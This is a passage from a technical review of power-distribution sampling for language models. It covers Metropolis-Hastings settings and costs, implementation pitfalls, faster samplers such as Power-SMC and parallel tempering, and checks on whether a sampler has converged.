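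Real endings are much longer, and small differences in S multiply. If S is 1% lower at each of 300 positions in the new ending than in the old one, the sampler accepts the candidate only 5% of the time, whereas it always accepts if S is 1% higher. In practice, the outcome of most decisions is nearly certain. Jiang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on seven datasets and found that between 67% and 95% of the possible accept-or-reject decisions they computed had an acceptance probability of at least 0.99 or at most 0.01.

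### Published settings

Zhou and colleagues reran the sampler as a baseline for their own variant and mostly kept the original settings.

| Setting | Karan and Du | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 4 | 4, but 5 for HumanEval |
| Block length | 192 tokens | 192, but 384 for GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 |
| Length limit | 3,072 tokens | 3,072, but 6,144 for GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 |
| Steps per block | 10 | 10 |
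| Proposal temperature | 1/α, but 0.5 for AlpacaEval 2.0 | 1/α |

AlpacaEval 2.0 is a set of 805 general requests, such as writing a movie review, which another language model grades.

Karan and Du tried several values of alpha on MATH500. Accuracy was highest at alpha = 4 but stayed fairly stable from alpha = 2 upwards. They also report results on MATH500, so choosing alpha = 4 may slightly inflate that score, though the flat curve suggests that the effect is small. Zhou and colleagues got a similar curve for their variant, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaging eight runs.

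The best alpha for code is less clear. Zhou and colleagues found that 5 worked better than 4 on HumanEval, while Karan and Du used 1.67 for their HumanEval pass@k curves because it did slightly better when k was small. Anyone testing a new task will probably need to choose alpha again, using problems excluded from the reported score.

Karan and Du also varied the number of steps per block. With no steps, the procedure is ordinary sampling at temperature 1/4, because each block extends the last without revision. Two steps raised MATH500 accuracy by 3 to 4 points over none, and increasing from two to ten added at most another 3 to 4. Accuracy was roughly stable beyond ten steps, and Zhou and colleagues also saw only minor gains past that point. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the first two steps per block, so a test with limited compute could start there.

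### How much it costs

The number of tokens the sampler generates grows with the square of the answer's length. Let B be the block length, N the number of steps per block, and T the length of the finished answer. At the k-th stage the text is kB tokens long, and a cut at a random position regenerates half of it on average, or kB/2 tokens. N steps regenerate N × kB/2. Adding this up over all T/B stages gives approximately

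N × T² / (4B) tokens, which is N × T / (4B) times the length of the answer.

Karan and Du's MATH500 answers average 679 tokens. With N = 10 and B = 192, the formula gives 6,790/768, or 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

This figure is too low for the algorithm as described. The approximation drops a term that matters when there are few blocks, and it omits the tokens the sampler generates when it first extends the text. *Power-SMC* gives a fuller formula, in which the multiplier is 1 + N(K + 1)/4 for an answer of K blocks. An answer of 679 tokens ends partway through its fourth block, so its four stages work on 192, 384, 576 and 679 tokens. Ten steps at each stage regenerate about 9,155 tokens, and generating the text initially adds 679, for a total of 14.5 times the length of the answer.

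| Answer length | Blocks | Short formula | Fuller formula | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 1 | 2.5× | 6× | 1,200 |
| 768 | 4 | 10× | 13.5× | 10,400 |
| 1,536 | 8 | 20× | 23.5× | 36,100 |
| 3,072 | 16 | 40× | 43.5× | 134,000 |
| 12,288 | 64 | 160× | 163.5× | 2,010,000 |

The answer length in the last row is well beyond the published limit, but reasoning models can write answers that long. Longer blocks reduce the computation needed. Doubling the block length along with the answer length, as Zhou and colleagues did for their harder benchmarks, keeps the multiplier the same. But each extension then adds more unrevised text, which the sampler may need more steps to improve.

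Estimating computation from the average answer length also gives too low a figure. Two answers of 300 and 1,058 tokens average 679, but by the short formula they require 31% more computation than two answers of 679 tokens each. A test should log the number of tokens the sampler generates, including those in rejected candidates.

Karan and Du compare the compute needed for power sampling on a set of problems with that of one epoch of GRPO training on a set of the same size, where GRPO samples eight answers per problem. Using the fuller count, power sampling would need more compute than the training. The sampler also needs that compute again for every new question, whereas training is done once.

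Running time depends on the software as well as the token count. The steps within one chain must run in sequence, because each proposal starts from the result of the last decision, but a program can run the chains for many questions in parallel. Using Qwen3.5-9B on a set of programming problems, Jiang and colleagues measured running times of 6.5, 12.2 and 18.4 times that of low-temperature sampling for 10, 20 and 30 steps. *Power-SMC* reports 18 and 28 times the running time of ordinary sampling for two 7-billion-parameter models on MATH500, but with blocks of 64 tokens, which make MH much slower than the published block length does. *mh-llm* is a third-party PyPI package built on the fast inference engine vLLM. Its developers claim that it cuts a MATH500 run from 30 hours with the official code to under one hour on the same kind of graphics processor.

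### Token probabilities

The acceptance step needs every token's log-probability under both the base model and the proposal. Inference software that samples at temperature 1/4 may return only one of the two, so it is important to check which. The sampler can't run on a service that returns text without probabilities or that can't continue from a partial answer.

If the software returns only the top few token probabilities at each position, a program can still estimate S well at most positions. At alpha = 4, missing tokens that each have a probability below 0.01 together add less than one millionth to S. The estimate is poor only where the model spreads its probability over very many tokens.

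The sampler should pass the prefix it keeps back to the model as tokens. Cobi Inc's *Power Sample*, another public implementation, converts the prefix to text and appends it to the prompt. The tokenizer can then split that text into different tokens, particularly if the prefix ends in the middle of a word, and the stored probabilities no longer match the tokens the model is conditioning on.

### Answers of different lengths

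Karan and Du's formulas assume that the current text and the candidate have the same length, but real answers stop when the model writes its end-of-text token. To handle this consistently, the sampler should count both endings in full, including that token, and treat everything after it as certain. Positions after the end then have S = 1 and don't change the ratio. The candidate should also be allowed to continue to the end of the current stage, even if the current text stops sooner.

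Cobi Inc's code departs from this in two ways. When a candidate stops early, the code compares it with only the same number of tokens from the old ending and ignores the rest. If the old ending had 100 more tokens with S = 0.99 at each, ignoring them multiplies the acceptance ratio by 0.37. The code therefore accepts the shorter candidate less often than it should, which partly hides the power distribution's preference for short texts. The code also limits each candidate to the length of the current text, so once the sampler accepts a shorter answer, it can't return to a longer one within the same stage.

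If the sampler picks the random position uniformly from the current text, the acceptance ratio also needs a correction when the text changes length. The sampler chooses a given position with probability 1/600 in a text of 600 tokens and 1/300 in a text of 300, so a move from the longer text to the shorter needs its ratio multiplied by 2. Zhou and colleagues include a general correction of this kind because their variant chooses positions unevenly. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) describes a simpler solution, which is to draw the position independently of the current text and leave the text unchanged if the position falls past its end.

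Cobi Inc's code stops and returns the answer if the text contains an end-of-text token when a block's steps finish. This saves a lot of computation, but an answer that finishes in the first block is never compared with answers longer than 192 tokens. Sampling strictly from the target would require carrying the finished answer through all the remaining stages.

### Proposal temperature and top-p

A low proposal temperature produces plausible candidates, but they tend to resemble the current text. In the earlier decoding example, the four tokens had probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. At temperature 1/4, the proposal model picks the third token only 0.7% of the time. If that token begins the best answer, the sampler will probably never find it with ten steps per block. Raising α while keeping the temperature at 1/α makes this worse, and in the limit every proposal reproduces the greedy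 answer.

At temperature 1, the proposal model picks the third token 15% of the time, but it writes the rest of the ending without sharpening. At alpha = 4, the acceptance ratio becomes the cube of the ratio of the new ending's probability to the old one's, so the sampler accepts an ending half as likely as the old one only one time in eight. A new ending of several hundred tokens will often be far less than half as likely. Karan and Du chose temperatures of 1/α for reasoning tasks and 0.5 for AlpacaEval by trying different values. At any temperature other than 1/α, the shortcut with S no longer holds, so the program has to use the general acceptance formula.

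Top-p sampling should be off during both the extensions and the proposals. With top-p at 0.95, applied after the temperature, the proposal model in this example could never produce the third or fourth token. The sampler could then never reach a text with either token at this point, and the convergence guarantee would fail. These may be the texts that the power distribution favours and low temperature misses. Top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, has the same effect. Some inference software reads these settings from a file supplied with the model, so whoever runs the test has to switch them off explicitly.

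## Faster and annealed samplers

Plain Metropolis-Hastings is slow because its steps must run in sequence. It also wastes many steps regenerating text from positions where the model had only one likely next token. Several newer samplers aim at the same power distribution with fewer sequential or wasted steps.

### Lookahead rollouts

The power distribution's weight for a token is its low-temperature weight multiplied by the lookahead factor, ζ. A sampler that could estimate ζ at each position could write the answer once, from left to right, and never revise it. Ji and colleagues estimate ζ from trial continuations, known as rollouts. Their basic algorithm chooses each token as follows:

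1. Take the K tokens that the base model considers most likely.
2. For each of these candidates, sample M continuations from the base model.
3. Raise the probability of each continuation to the power α − 1 and average the M results. This is the estimate of ζ.
4. Multiply the estimate by the candidate's own probability raised to the power α.
5. Rescale these weights so that they sum to 1, correct them for bias and draw a token.

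The estimate is right on average, but a single run can be far off when the continuations are long, because a few unusually probable ones can account for most of the average. Suppose a candidate token has one continuation with probability 0.05, and the rest of its probability is spread over a very large number of unlikely ones. There is a 66% chance that none of eight rollouts produces the important continuation, and the estimate is then close to zero. If exactly one does, the estimate is 2.5 times too high.

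Rescaling also introduces a bias, because it divides one noisy estimate by a sum of noisy estimates. The bias is roughly c/M for some constant c. Ji and colleagues reduce it with the jackknife, a standard statistical correction. The program recalculates the token's probability M times, leaving out a different rollout each time, so each result has a bias of about c/(M − 1). It then multiplies the full estimate by M and subtracts M − 1 times the average of the leave-one-out estimates. This cancels the c/M term, leaving a bias that shrinks with 1/M².

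With eight rollouts, a full estimate of 0.60 and a leave-one-out average of 0.58 give a corrected estimate of 8 × 0.60 − 7 × 0.58 = 0.74. The same calculation turns 0.90 and 0.88 into 1.04, so a program has to handle "probabilities" outside the range from 0 to 1. The correction still seems worthwhile, because scores fell by an average of 4.29% across three models and three benchmarks without it.

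Ji and colleagues set both K and M to 8, so each choice takes 64 rollouts. Choosing every token of a 600-token answer this way would take 38,400 rollouts. For the benchmarks they used a version that needs less compute because it applies the lookahead to 192-token blocks. The method also allows rollouts to stop after a fixed number of tokens, but this introduces an error that extra rollouts can't remove. A candidate gets too much weight if its continuations are predictable up to the cutoff but become less predictable afterwards. The sampler also never picks a token outside the top eight.

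On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method took 0.22 minutes per question, compared with 2.5 minutes for MH. The speed-up was smallest on GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B, where the method took 0.25 minutes and MH took 0.63. The method was thus about 2.5 to 11 times faster, though Ji and colleagues compared it only with their own MH runs.

Across three 7-billion-parameter base models, the lookahead sampler scored 0.2 to 4.0 points above MH in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was HumanEval with Qwen2.5-7B, where the score rose from 62.2% with MH to 75.6%. That gain of 22 problems needs confirmation, and the one independent test didn't reproduce it. Zhou and colleagues ran their own version of the sampler on the same model and benchmark and got 66.2%, slightly below their MH score of 66.8%.

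### Power-SMC: many candidates at once

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) doesn't look ahead. It writes many candidate answers side by side and regularly replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones. *Power-SMC* applies it to the power distribution with 64 candidates, usually called particles:

1. Extend every candidate by one token, sampled at temperature 1/α.
2. Multiply each candidate's weight by S at that position, the same sum that decides acceptance in MH with proposals at temperature 1/α.
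3. Every 64 tokens, check how uneven the weights are. If they are too uneven, resample the candidates and make all the weights equal again.
4. When a candidate writes its end-of-text token, stop extending it and freeze its weight.
5. When all the candidates have finished, draw one of them with probability proportional to its weight.

In the two-token example at alpha = 2, about 38% of the candidates start with a and 62% with b. At the second token, S is 1 after a and 0.5 after b, so the candidates that started with b lose half their weight. The sequence ab then has 0.38/(0.38 + 0.31), or 55%, of the total weight, which is the correct share.

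*Power-SMC* also proves that 1/α is the best temperature for this purpose. Sampling at this temperature is the only way of choosing the next token from the text so far that makes the weight update independent of which token the candidate draws. The weights can still become unequal, because some candidates pass through more uncertain positions than others.

The effective sample size measures how uneven the weights are. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Four candidates with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 1/0.52, or about 1.9. *Power-SMC* resamples when the value falls below half the number of candidates, so it would resample this second group.

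To resample, the program lays the weights end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and places four evenly spaced markers on it, starting from a random offset. With an offset of 0.1, the markers fall at 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. The first three land on the heavy candidate and the last on the third candidate, so the program keeps three copies of the heavy candidate and one of the third, and drops the other two. The copies then diverge because the program samples the next tokens for each one separately.

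Without resampling, the MATH500 score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 76.2% to 72.6%. Resampling at every check gave 75.2%. But resampling selects candidates based on their text so far, as the early stages of the block-by-block MH sampler do, so it can discard an opening that passes through an uncertain stretch just before a highly probable derivation. MH can later cut the text near the start and try that opening again, but SMC cannot recover an opening once all its copies are gone.

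### Raising alpha gradually

To avoid discarding candidates too early, *Power-SMC* starts with alpha = 1 and raises it in equal steps to 4 over the first 100 tokens, while the sampling temperature falls from 1 to 1/4. Whenever alpha rises, the program multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of its text so far, raised to the power of the increase. If alpha rises by 0.5 and one candidate's text is 100 times as likely as another's, its weight relative to the other grows tenfold. These updates make up for the weaker sharpening of the earlier tokens, so the final target is the same as without the schedule.

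| Tokens until alpha reaches 4 | MATH500 score | Effective sample size after 64 tokens (out of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0% | 14.5 |
| 50 | 75.0% | 19.0 |
| 100 | 76.2% | 27.5 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 35.5 |
| 400 | 75.4% | 48.0 |

A slower schedule always keeps more candidates, but the score stops improving after 100 tokens. *Power-SMC* attributes this to candidates committing to weak approaches before the weights are strong enough to separate them. The score changes little between 50 and 200 tokens, so the exact value probably isn't critical. These scores come from the same benchmark as the main results, so choosing the best row slightly inflates those results.

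### What Power-SMC costs

With 64 candidates, Power-SMC generates about 64 tokens for each token of the answer, while MH at its published settings generates about 14.5 for a 679-token answer. Power-SMC therefore needs more computation at this length, but it can run its candidates in parallel. Generating text for a single question leaves most of a graphics processor idle, so adding 63 more candidates takes little extra time. Across four models and four benchmarks, *Power-SMC* reports that the method takes 0.76 to 3.14 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 10 to 43 times for MH.

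That comparison is only against the paper's own MH runs, which used 64-token blocks. Blocks of that size raise MH's token count to about 32 times the length of such an answer. Neither method used specialized inference software. A full benchmark run can also keep the processor busy by working on many questions at once, which makes the 64-fold token count matter much more than it does for one question.

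Storing shared text only once keeps memory use modest, because after resampling the 64 candidates typically descend from only about 14 different ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, peak memory rose from 15.5 to 18.4 gigabytes. The program needs direct access to the model's stored internal state because it has to copy that state along with each candidate.

*Power-SMC* reports scores close to or above MH's, such as 76.1% against 74.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Other researchers report mixed results. Zhou and colleagues' version of SMC beat their MH by 5.8 points on that model and benchmark but scored 4.6 points lower on HumanEval. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* tested Power-SMC on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, where it scored 61.7% with Qwen3-4B and 65.0% with Qwen3-8B, against 70.7% and 72.7% for ordinary sampling. With only 60 problems, a nine-point gap is about five problems, but both models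 scored lower with Power-SMC. A plausible reason is that hard problems need long answers, so the weights can become more uneven and resampling has more chances to discard a good approach.

### Parallel tempering

A sharp chain tends to get stuck because most of its candidates resemble the current text, while a chain at alpha = 1 moves easily but often produces poor answers. Parallel tempering, a method from statistical physics, runs both kinds of chain together and lets them exchange texts. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* adapts it to power sampling.

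The method runs a ladder of chains, each with its own alpha. After every block, each chain takes its usual MH steps. Then the program goes through neighbouring pairs, from the flattest chain to the sharpest, and proposes to swap their texts. If the flatter chain has exponent α₁ and text x, and the sharper one has exponent α₂ and text y, they swap with probability

min{1, [p(x) / p(y)]^(α₂ − α₁)}

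or, in logarithms, min{1, exp[(α₂ − α₁) × (log p(x) − log p(y))]}. A text that is more likely under the base model always moves up to the sharper chain, and a less likely one moves up only sometimes. Both probabilities are already in memory, so a swap needs no further work from the model. The sharpest chain supplies the answer.

The two-token example shows why these swaps leave every chain's target unchanged. Suppose a flat chain runs at alpha = 1 and a sharp one at alpha = 2. If the flat chain has ab (probability 0.44) and the sharp one has ba (0.28), the ratio is 1.57 and they always swap. If the sharp chain already has ab and the flat one has ba, they swap with probability 0.28/0.44, or 0.64. Under the two targets, the arrangement with ab in the sharp chain is 1.57 times as common as its opposite, but it is only 0.64 times as likely to be swapped when it occurs. Swaps therefore happen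 equally often in both directions.

Real answers differ in probability by much more than this, so the ladder needs intermediate rungs. If the flat chain's text has a log-probability 5 lower than the sharp chain's, the chance of a swap is 3 in 10 million when the exponents are 1 and 4, but 8% when the exponents differ by 0.5. A reasonable first choice is to multiply alpha by the same factor at each rung, as in 1, 2 and 4. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* then adjusts the intermediate values until every pair swaps about equally often, because a pair that rarely swaps would keep text from moving between the chains above and below it.

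For the swaps to help, a flat chain must be able to turn a short answer back into a long one. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* therefore lets every candidate run to the end of the current stage. The early-stopping code that Karan and Du used doesn't, so it has the same fault as Cobi Inc's. In a two-token example at alpha = 2, where the model is always equally likely to stop or continue, a sampler with this fault ends up with half of its probability misplaced, however long it runs.

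With Qwen3-8B, parallel tempering scored 88.0% on MATH500. Ordinary sampling scored 83.9% and single-chain MH 82.2%, so on this stronger model plain power sampling lowered the score. Two controls help explain the gain:

| Sampler, Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, same number of generated tokens | 85.6% | 59.1% | 75.3% |
| Same chains, no swaps | 86.0% | 57.6% | 76.7% |
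| Parallel tempering | 88.0% | 60.1% | 78.3% |

Much of the improvement over plain MH on MATH500 therefore came from extra steps or extra chains, and the swaps added about two points. Swapping also helped the smaller Qwen3-4B, by 1.3 to 2.6 points. On AIME, swapping made a difference of one problem for Qwen3-8B, so the main evidence for swaps is that they helped in all six comparisons.

Running the chains as a batch kept the extra time low. Compared with the paper's own single chain, four chains took 1.03 times as long with Qwen3-8B, and three took 1.72 times as long with Qwen3.5-9B. The model's stored state for the text took up 3.7 and 2.5 times as much memory, respectively, and the number of generated tokens still grows roughly with the number of chains.

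### Three kinds of annealing

Annealing means approaching a difficult target through a series of easier ones, and these samplers do it in three different ways.

| What varies | Where it appears | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The length of the text | MH in blocks; SMC token by token | The sampler favours openings that are likely in themselves, whatever they lead to |
| Alpha, over time | Power-SMC's first 100 tokens | A fast rise leaves too few candidates, and a slow one lets them commit to weak openings |
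| Alpha, across parallel chains | Parallel tempering | Chains with very different exponents almost never swap |

Annealing over length or over time only moves from easier targets to harder ones. A sampler that loses a good opening early has to find it again under a harder target, or can't recover it at all. Parallel tempering keeps the easy targets available throughout, so a new approach can reach the sharp chain even late. This takes more memory and computation, because the flat chains keep running even though they never supply the answer directly.

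Some samplers combine these approaches. Power-SMC anneals over length and alpha together, and parallel tempering extends its texts in blocks. Anyone who reports that a sampler was "annealed" therefore needs to specify what changed and how quickly.

### Resampling at uncertain positions

Plain MH chooses its cut points uniformly, so most fall in the middle of routine work, such as finishing a calculation or closing a bracket. Resampling from there usually produces the same approach in slightly different words.

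Zhou and colleagues use the entropy of the next-token probabilities to find positions where several tokens were plausible. Entropy often stays high for a while after such a position, so they measure the increase from one position to the next and count any decrease as zero. They then pick a cut with probability proportional to the fourth power of this increase. If three positions have increases of 2, 1 and 0.5, their chances are 94%, 6% and 0.4%. The first token has no earlier position to compare with, so a program has to give it a nonzero chance separately.

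To test the idea, they took answers to MATH500 problems and regenerated the ending 16 times from each of several positions. The number of different final answers was 63% of the number of attempts when starting from positions with large jumps, and 47% from positions with very small jumps. Large jumps seem to mark more consequential positions, but the difference is modest. An ending that starts at a routine token still includes later decisions, and starting earlier leaves more text to vary, regardless of the entropy.

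Uneven cuts, like changes in length, require a correction to the acceptance ratio. The extra factor is

(chance of picking this position in the new text) / (chance of picking it in the current text)

The current and new texts are identical before the cut, so the jump at the cut is the same in both. Only the totals used for rescaling differ, and the factor reduces to the current text's total divided by the new text's total. If the powered jumps add up to 20 in the current text and 40 in the new one, the factor is 1/2, because the same cut is half as likely to be chosen in the new text. The software already computes the entropies while generating, so the correction takes almost no extra computation.

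Zhou and colleagues also prove a speed-up for an idealized model of reasoning in which a text contains k equally balanced decisions and everything else is fixed. The number of steps needed to approach the target grows with k when cuts are based on entropy, but with uniform cuts it grows at least as fast as the length of the text divided by the position of its first decision. That ratio is 100 if the first decision comes at token 10 of 1,000. The proof assumes that entropy jumps occur at every decision and nowhere else, which isn't true of real text.

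The measured gain depends on the model. On MATH500, averaged over eight runs, entropy-based cuts raised the score from 73.1% to 79.0% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only from 68.7% to 68.8% with Phi-4-mini-instruct. The method beat uniform cuts for all five models on all four benchmarks, often by less than one percentage point.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, use entropy mainly to save time. Their sampler, Entropy-Guided Power Sampling, makes three changes to MH:

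- If no position in a new block has an entropy above a threshold, the sampler skips the MH steps for that block.
- Otherwise, it cuts at or shortly before a position with high entropy. The "local" version cuts only within the newest block, and the "global" version can cut anywhere in the text.
- Each step generates five candidate endings instead of one.

With several candidates, the sampler computes the usual MH ratio w for each. It picks one with probability proportional to w, then accepts it with probability min{1, W / (W − w + 1)}, where W is the sum of the ratios. Suppose five candidates have ratios 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so W = 3. The sampler picks the first candidate two times in three and then always accepts it. If it picks the second, it accepts with probability 3/3.5, or 86%. With a single candidate, the formula reduces to the ordinary MH rule.

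Guo and colleagues leave out the extra factor for uneven cuts, so their sampler only approximates the power distribution. They measured the effect of this omission for the local version with one candidate per step. Including the factor would have changed the acceptance ratio by less than about 10% in two-thirds of steps, with no consistent direction. The sampler could never have reversed about 1.4% of the moves it accepted. The likelihoods of the local version's answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of MH, while the global version's were higher. The local version therefore resembles an MH run, which may itself not have reached the target distribution.

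The speed-ups with Qwen2.5-Math-7B depend on the entropy threshold:

| Benchmark | Local version | Global version |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 3.5 to 8.5 times | 1.1 to 4.5 times |
| HumanEval | 9.3 to 12.6 times | 4.0 to 9.5 times |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.8 to 6.1 times | 1.1 to 2.8 times |

These are all relative to Guo and colleagues' own MH program, and both programs use the same inference software, which makes the comparison fairer than most. HumanEval benefits most, probably because 57% of its blocks have low entropy throughout.

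The best speeds and the best scores come from different settings. The 8.5-fold speed-up on MATH500 requires the highest threshold, where accuracy dropped, while the headline scores use whichever of four thresholds did best on each benchmark. Over eight repeated runs at the lower thresholds, the improvement over MH was statistically significant on MATH500, but scores on HumanEval and GPQA were about the same as MH's. The local version can't correct a bad opening once it has moved on to the next block. It did better than the global version on code, but the global version generally did better on mathematics and science.

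### Prefetching and distillation

PreSTO, from Jiang and colleagues, speeds up MH without changing the distribution of its results. It generates several future candidates in one batch, before the sampler has accepted or rejected the earlier ones. This is possible when each cut falls at or before the previous one. If one step regenerates from token 300 and the next from token 120, the second candidate's new ending depends only on the first 120 tokens, which the first step can't change. If the next cut is at token 400 instead, the program has to wait, unless the sampler rejects the first candidate.

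Most acceptance decisions are nearly certain, so PreSTO can also predict which candidates it will need. Compared with Jiang and colleagues' own runs of each sampler, the median speed-up was 1.71 times for plain MH and 1.91 times for MH with entropy-based cuts. None of their 105 combinations of sampler, model and dataset became slower. PreSTO generates some candidates it never uses, so it saves time but not computation.

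In *Sharpen Without Search*, Potraghloo and colleagues use distillation, which moves the extra computation into training, so the new model needs only the ordinary amount to answer. This suits someone with many questions to answer. It is less useful for testing a base model, because the new model has different weights and an improvement could come partly from other effects of the training. Such training can also make answers very short, as it did for Talwar and colleagues.

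### Choosing a sampler

Scores from different papers aren't comparable. For plain MH with Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, Ji and colleagues report 62.2%, Zhou and colleagues 66.8% and *Power-SMC* 76.2%. These differences are larger than most of the gains that any of the papers claims for its new method. Zhou and colleagues provide the broadest comparison within one setup, although they wrote the competing samplers themselves and their own method comes out on top:

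| Sampler | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 62.3% | 64.3% | 68.3% | 55.8% |
| MH, uniform cuts | 67.4% | 66.8% | 73.1% | 59.8% |
| Lookahead rollouts | 70.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% | 51.2% |
| SMC | 69.8% | 64.9% | 78.9% | 55.2% |
| MH, entropy-based cuts | 71.9% | 68.9% | 79.0% | 59.9% |

All three alternatives beat plain MH on mathematics, but lookahead rollouts and SMC did worse than plain MH on code. Anyone testing a model on both should therefore try samplers on both before choosing a sampler.

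Speed-ups are even harder to compare than scores. The mh-llm developers claim that better software alone made plain MH about 30 times faster, a larger gain than most of these methods show over their baselines. In the table below, an asterisk marks a speed-up measured only against the researchers' own MH runs.

| Method | What it needs | What it costs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MH | Token probabilities, and the ability to continue a partial text | About 14.5 times the tokens of a 679-token answer, mostly in sequence | As a reference for checking faster samplers |
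| Lookahead rollouts | Many short continuations at each choice | 64 rollouts per choice; 2.5 to 11 times faster than MH* | When a single pass matters and the top few tokens cover the real options |
| Power-SMC | Access to the model's stored state, and memory for 64 candidates | About 64 times the tokens; 0.8 to 3.1 times the running time of ordinary sampling* | For a few questions with fairly short answers, on hardware with spare capacity |
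| Parallel tempering | A tuned ladder, and memory for three or four chains | Roughly one chain's tokens for each rung; 1.03 to 1.72 times the running time of one chain* | For hard problems where a single chain gets stuck |
| MH with entropy-based cuts | The entropy at each position | The same number of steps as MH, with longer endings if the cuts come earlier | As the first improvement to try, since the target stays the same |
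| Entropy-Guided Power Sampling | An entropy threshold chosen on separate problems | 1.1 to 12.6 times faster than MH* | For large runs where an approximate target is acceptable |
| PreSTO | Inference software that batches requests and reuses shared text | Extra unused candidates; typically 1.7 times faster than MH* | When MH has to stay exactly as it is |
| Distillation | Training data and a training run | A one-off training cost, then ordinary sampling | For heavy use of a model, rather than tests of the original one |

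## Checking whether the sampler reached its target

Most of these samplers match the power distribution only with unlimited steps, candidates or rollouts. With a realistic number of these, a sampler may act as a search, keeping the most likely text it finds. In the two-token example at alpha = 2, a correct sampler returns ab in 55% of runs, and ba and bb in 22% each, while a perfect search returns ab every time.

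A search that stops before reaching the power distribution can raise a benchmark score, just as a correct sampler can. The power distribution's score depends only on the model, the questions and alpha, so any two correct samplers should give the same score, and running them for longer shouldn't change it. The score of an unfinished search also depends on where it started and when it stopped, and more computation may lower it. A high score from such a search still shows that the model's own probabilities can lead to good answers, but it is weak evidence about the power distribution.

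A sensible first check is to run the code on a made-up model with a handful of tokens. Such a model can write few enough texts to list them all, compute their exact probabilities and compare these with how often the sampler produces each one over several thousand runs. This catches coding errors, such as a wrong acceptance ratio, but it can't show that ten steps per block are enough for a 600-token answer. That requires less direct checks.

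### Checks for a Markov chain

A likelihood trace plots the log-probability of the current text after every step. If the trace is still climbing, the chain hasn't converged. After convergence, the trace should fluctuate around a stable level. A flat trace can mean either that the chain is stuck or that the target puts nearly all its probability on one text.

Talwar and colleagues ran MH for 400 steps and compared it with what they call a greedy hill-climber, which drops the q terms from the acceptance probability and accepts or rejects text based only on its likelihood. As alpha rose, the q terms made less difference, the sampler accepted almost only more likely texts, and the chains got stuck in high-probability regions. They concluded that MH improves reasoning because it finds likely text, not because it converges to its target.

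The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a chain without the q terms can still be a proper sampler. If the proposals come from the base model at temperature 1, dropping the q terms gives an exact MH sampler for alpha + 1. At alpha = 4, the "hill-climber" would then sample from the power distribution at alpha = 5, so its output should look similar. The q terms matter a great deal when proposals are drawn at temperature 1/alpha, as Karan and Du did for reasoning tasks. If a new ending is half as likely as the old one and the products of S are equal, the full rule always accepts it, but at alpha = 4 the rule without the q terms accepts it only one time in 16. The stagnation is better evidence of a problem, although a sharper target would also make chains move less.

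A high acceptance rate can be misleading. At temperature 1/α, the sampler always accepts when it regenerates only the last token, so cuts near the end can keep the rate high even if the approach to the problem never changes. Separate rates for early and late cuts are more useful, as is a count of how often an accepted move changes the final answer.

The most informative routine check is to start several chains from very different answers. One chain might start from a complete proof by induction and another from a proof by contradiction. Both run on the full-length target, and the tester compares their log-probabilities, lengths and final answers. If the results still depend on the starting text, the chains haven't converged. Starting every chain from a sample at temperature 1/4 makes this check much weaker, because those samples tend to share an opening. Even if the chains agree, they may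 all have missed an approach that none of them started with.

Zhou and colleagues point out that uniform cuts rarely revisit an early decision, which is why chains get stuck in this way. If the decision comes at token 20 of a 600-token answer, the chain needs about 88 steps for a 95% chance of resampling that token at least once, and it may reject the result.

Samplers that have reached the same target should also produce the same distribution of answers. Zhou and colleagues plotted the log-probabilities of MATH500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that MH with entropy-based cuts produced more likely answers than MH with uniform cuts. Both samplers have the same target, so if both are implemented correctly, at least one had not reached it. This is simpler evidence of incomplete convergence than the comparison with a hill-climber.

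Theory is little help in choosing the number of steps. A chain's mixing time is the number of steps it needs to get within a chosen distance of its target from the worst starting point. Karan and Du warn that it can be exponentially long. Zhou and colleagues give a more encouraging bound, which grows with the number of decisions in a text, but it assumes that all complete texts are about equally likely under the target. If their probabilities can differ from equality by a factor of 100, the bound becomes 10,000 times larger. The bound also assumes a chain that works on the full length from the start, rather than block by block.

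*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) studies BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with a sampler that redraws one token at a time. The sampler mixed quickly at temperatures of about 1 and above, where its mixing time grew only slightly faster than the length of the text. Power sampling at alpha = 4 corresponds to a temperature of 1/4, so this result doesn't show that it mixes quickly.

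### Checks for a population of candidates

For SMC, the main things to record are the effective sample size and the number of distinct ancestors. When Talwar and colleagues ran Power-SMC with 64 candidates at alpha = 4, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end of the run the candidates shared only 6 distinct prefixes.

The effective sample size falls because each candidate's log-weight is a sum with one term per token, so differences between candidates build up. If the log-weights follow a bell curve with variance v, the effective sample size is roughly 64 × e^(−v), so a fall to 8 corresponds to a variance of about 2.1. Checking every 32 tokens would halve the variance at each check and leave an effective sample size of about 23, but resampling more often also gives the sampler more chances to discard a good opening.

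*Power-SMC* reports a much milder decline, so a fall to 8 may not be typical. In its runs that resampled at every check, the effective sample size after 64 tokens averaged 45. Those runs raised alpha gradually, which Talwar and colleagues don't mention in their description of the method, and they used a model specialized in mathematics. The average may also include late checks, when many candidates have finished and their weights no longer change.

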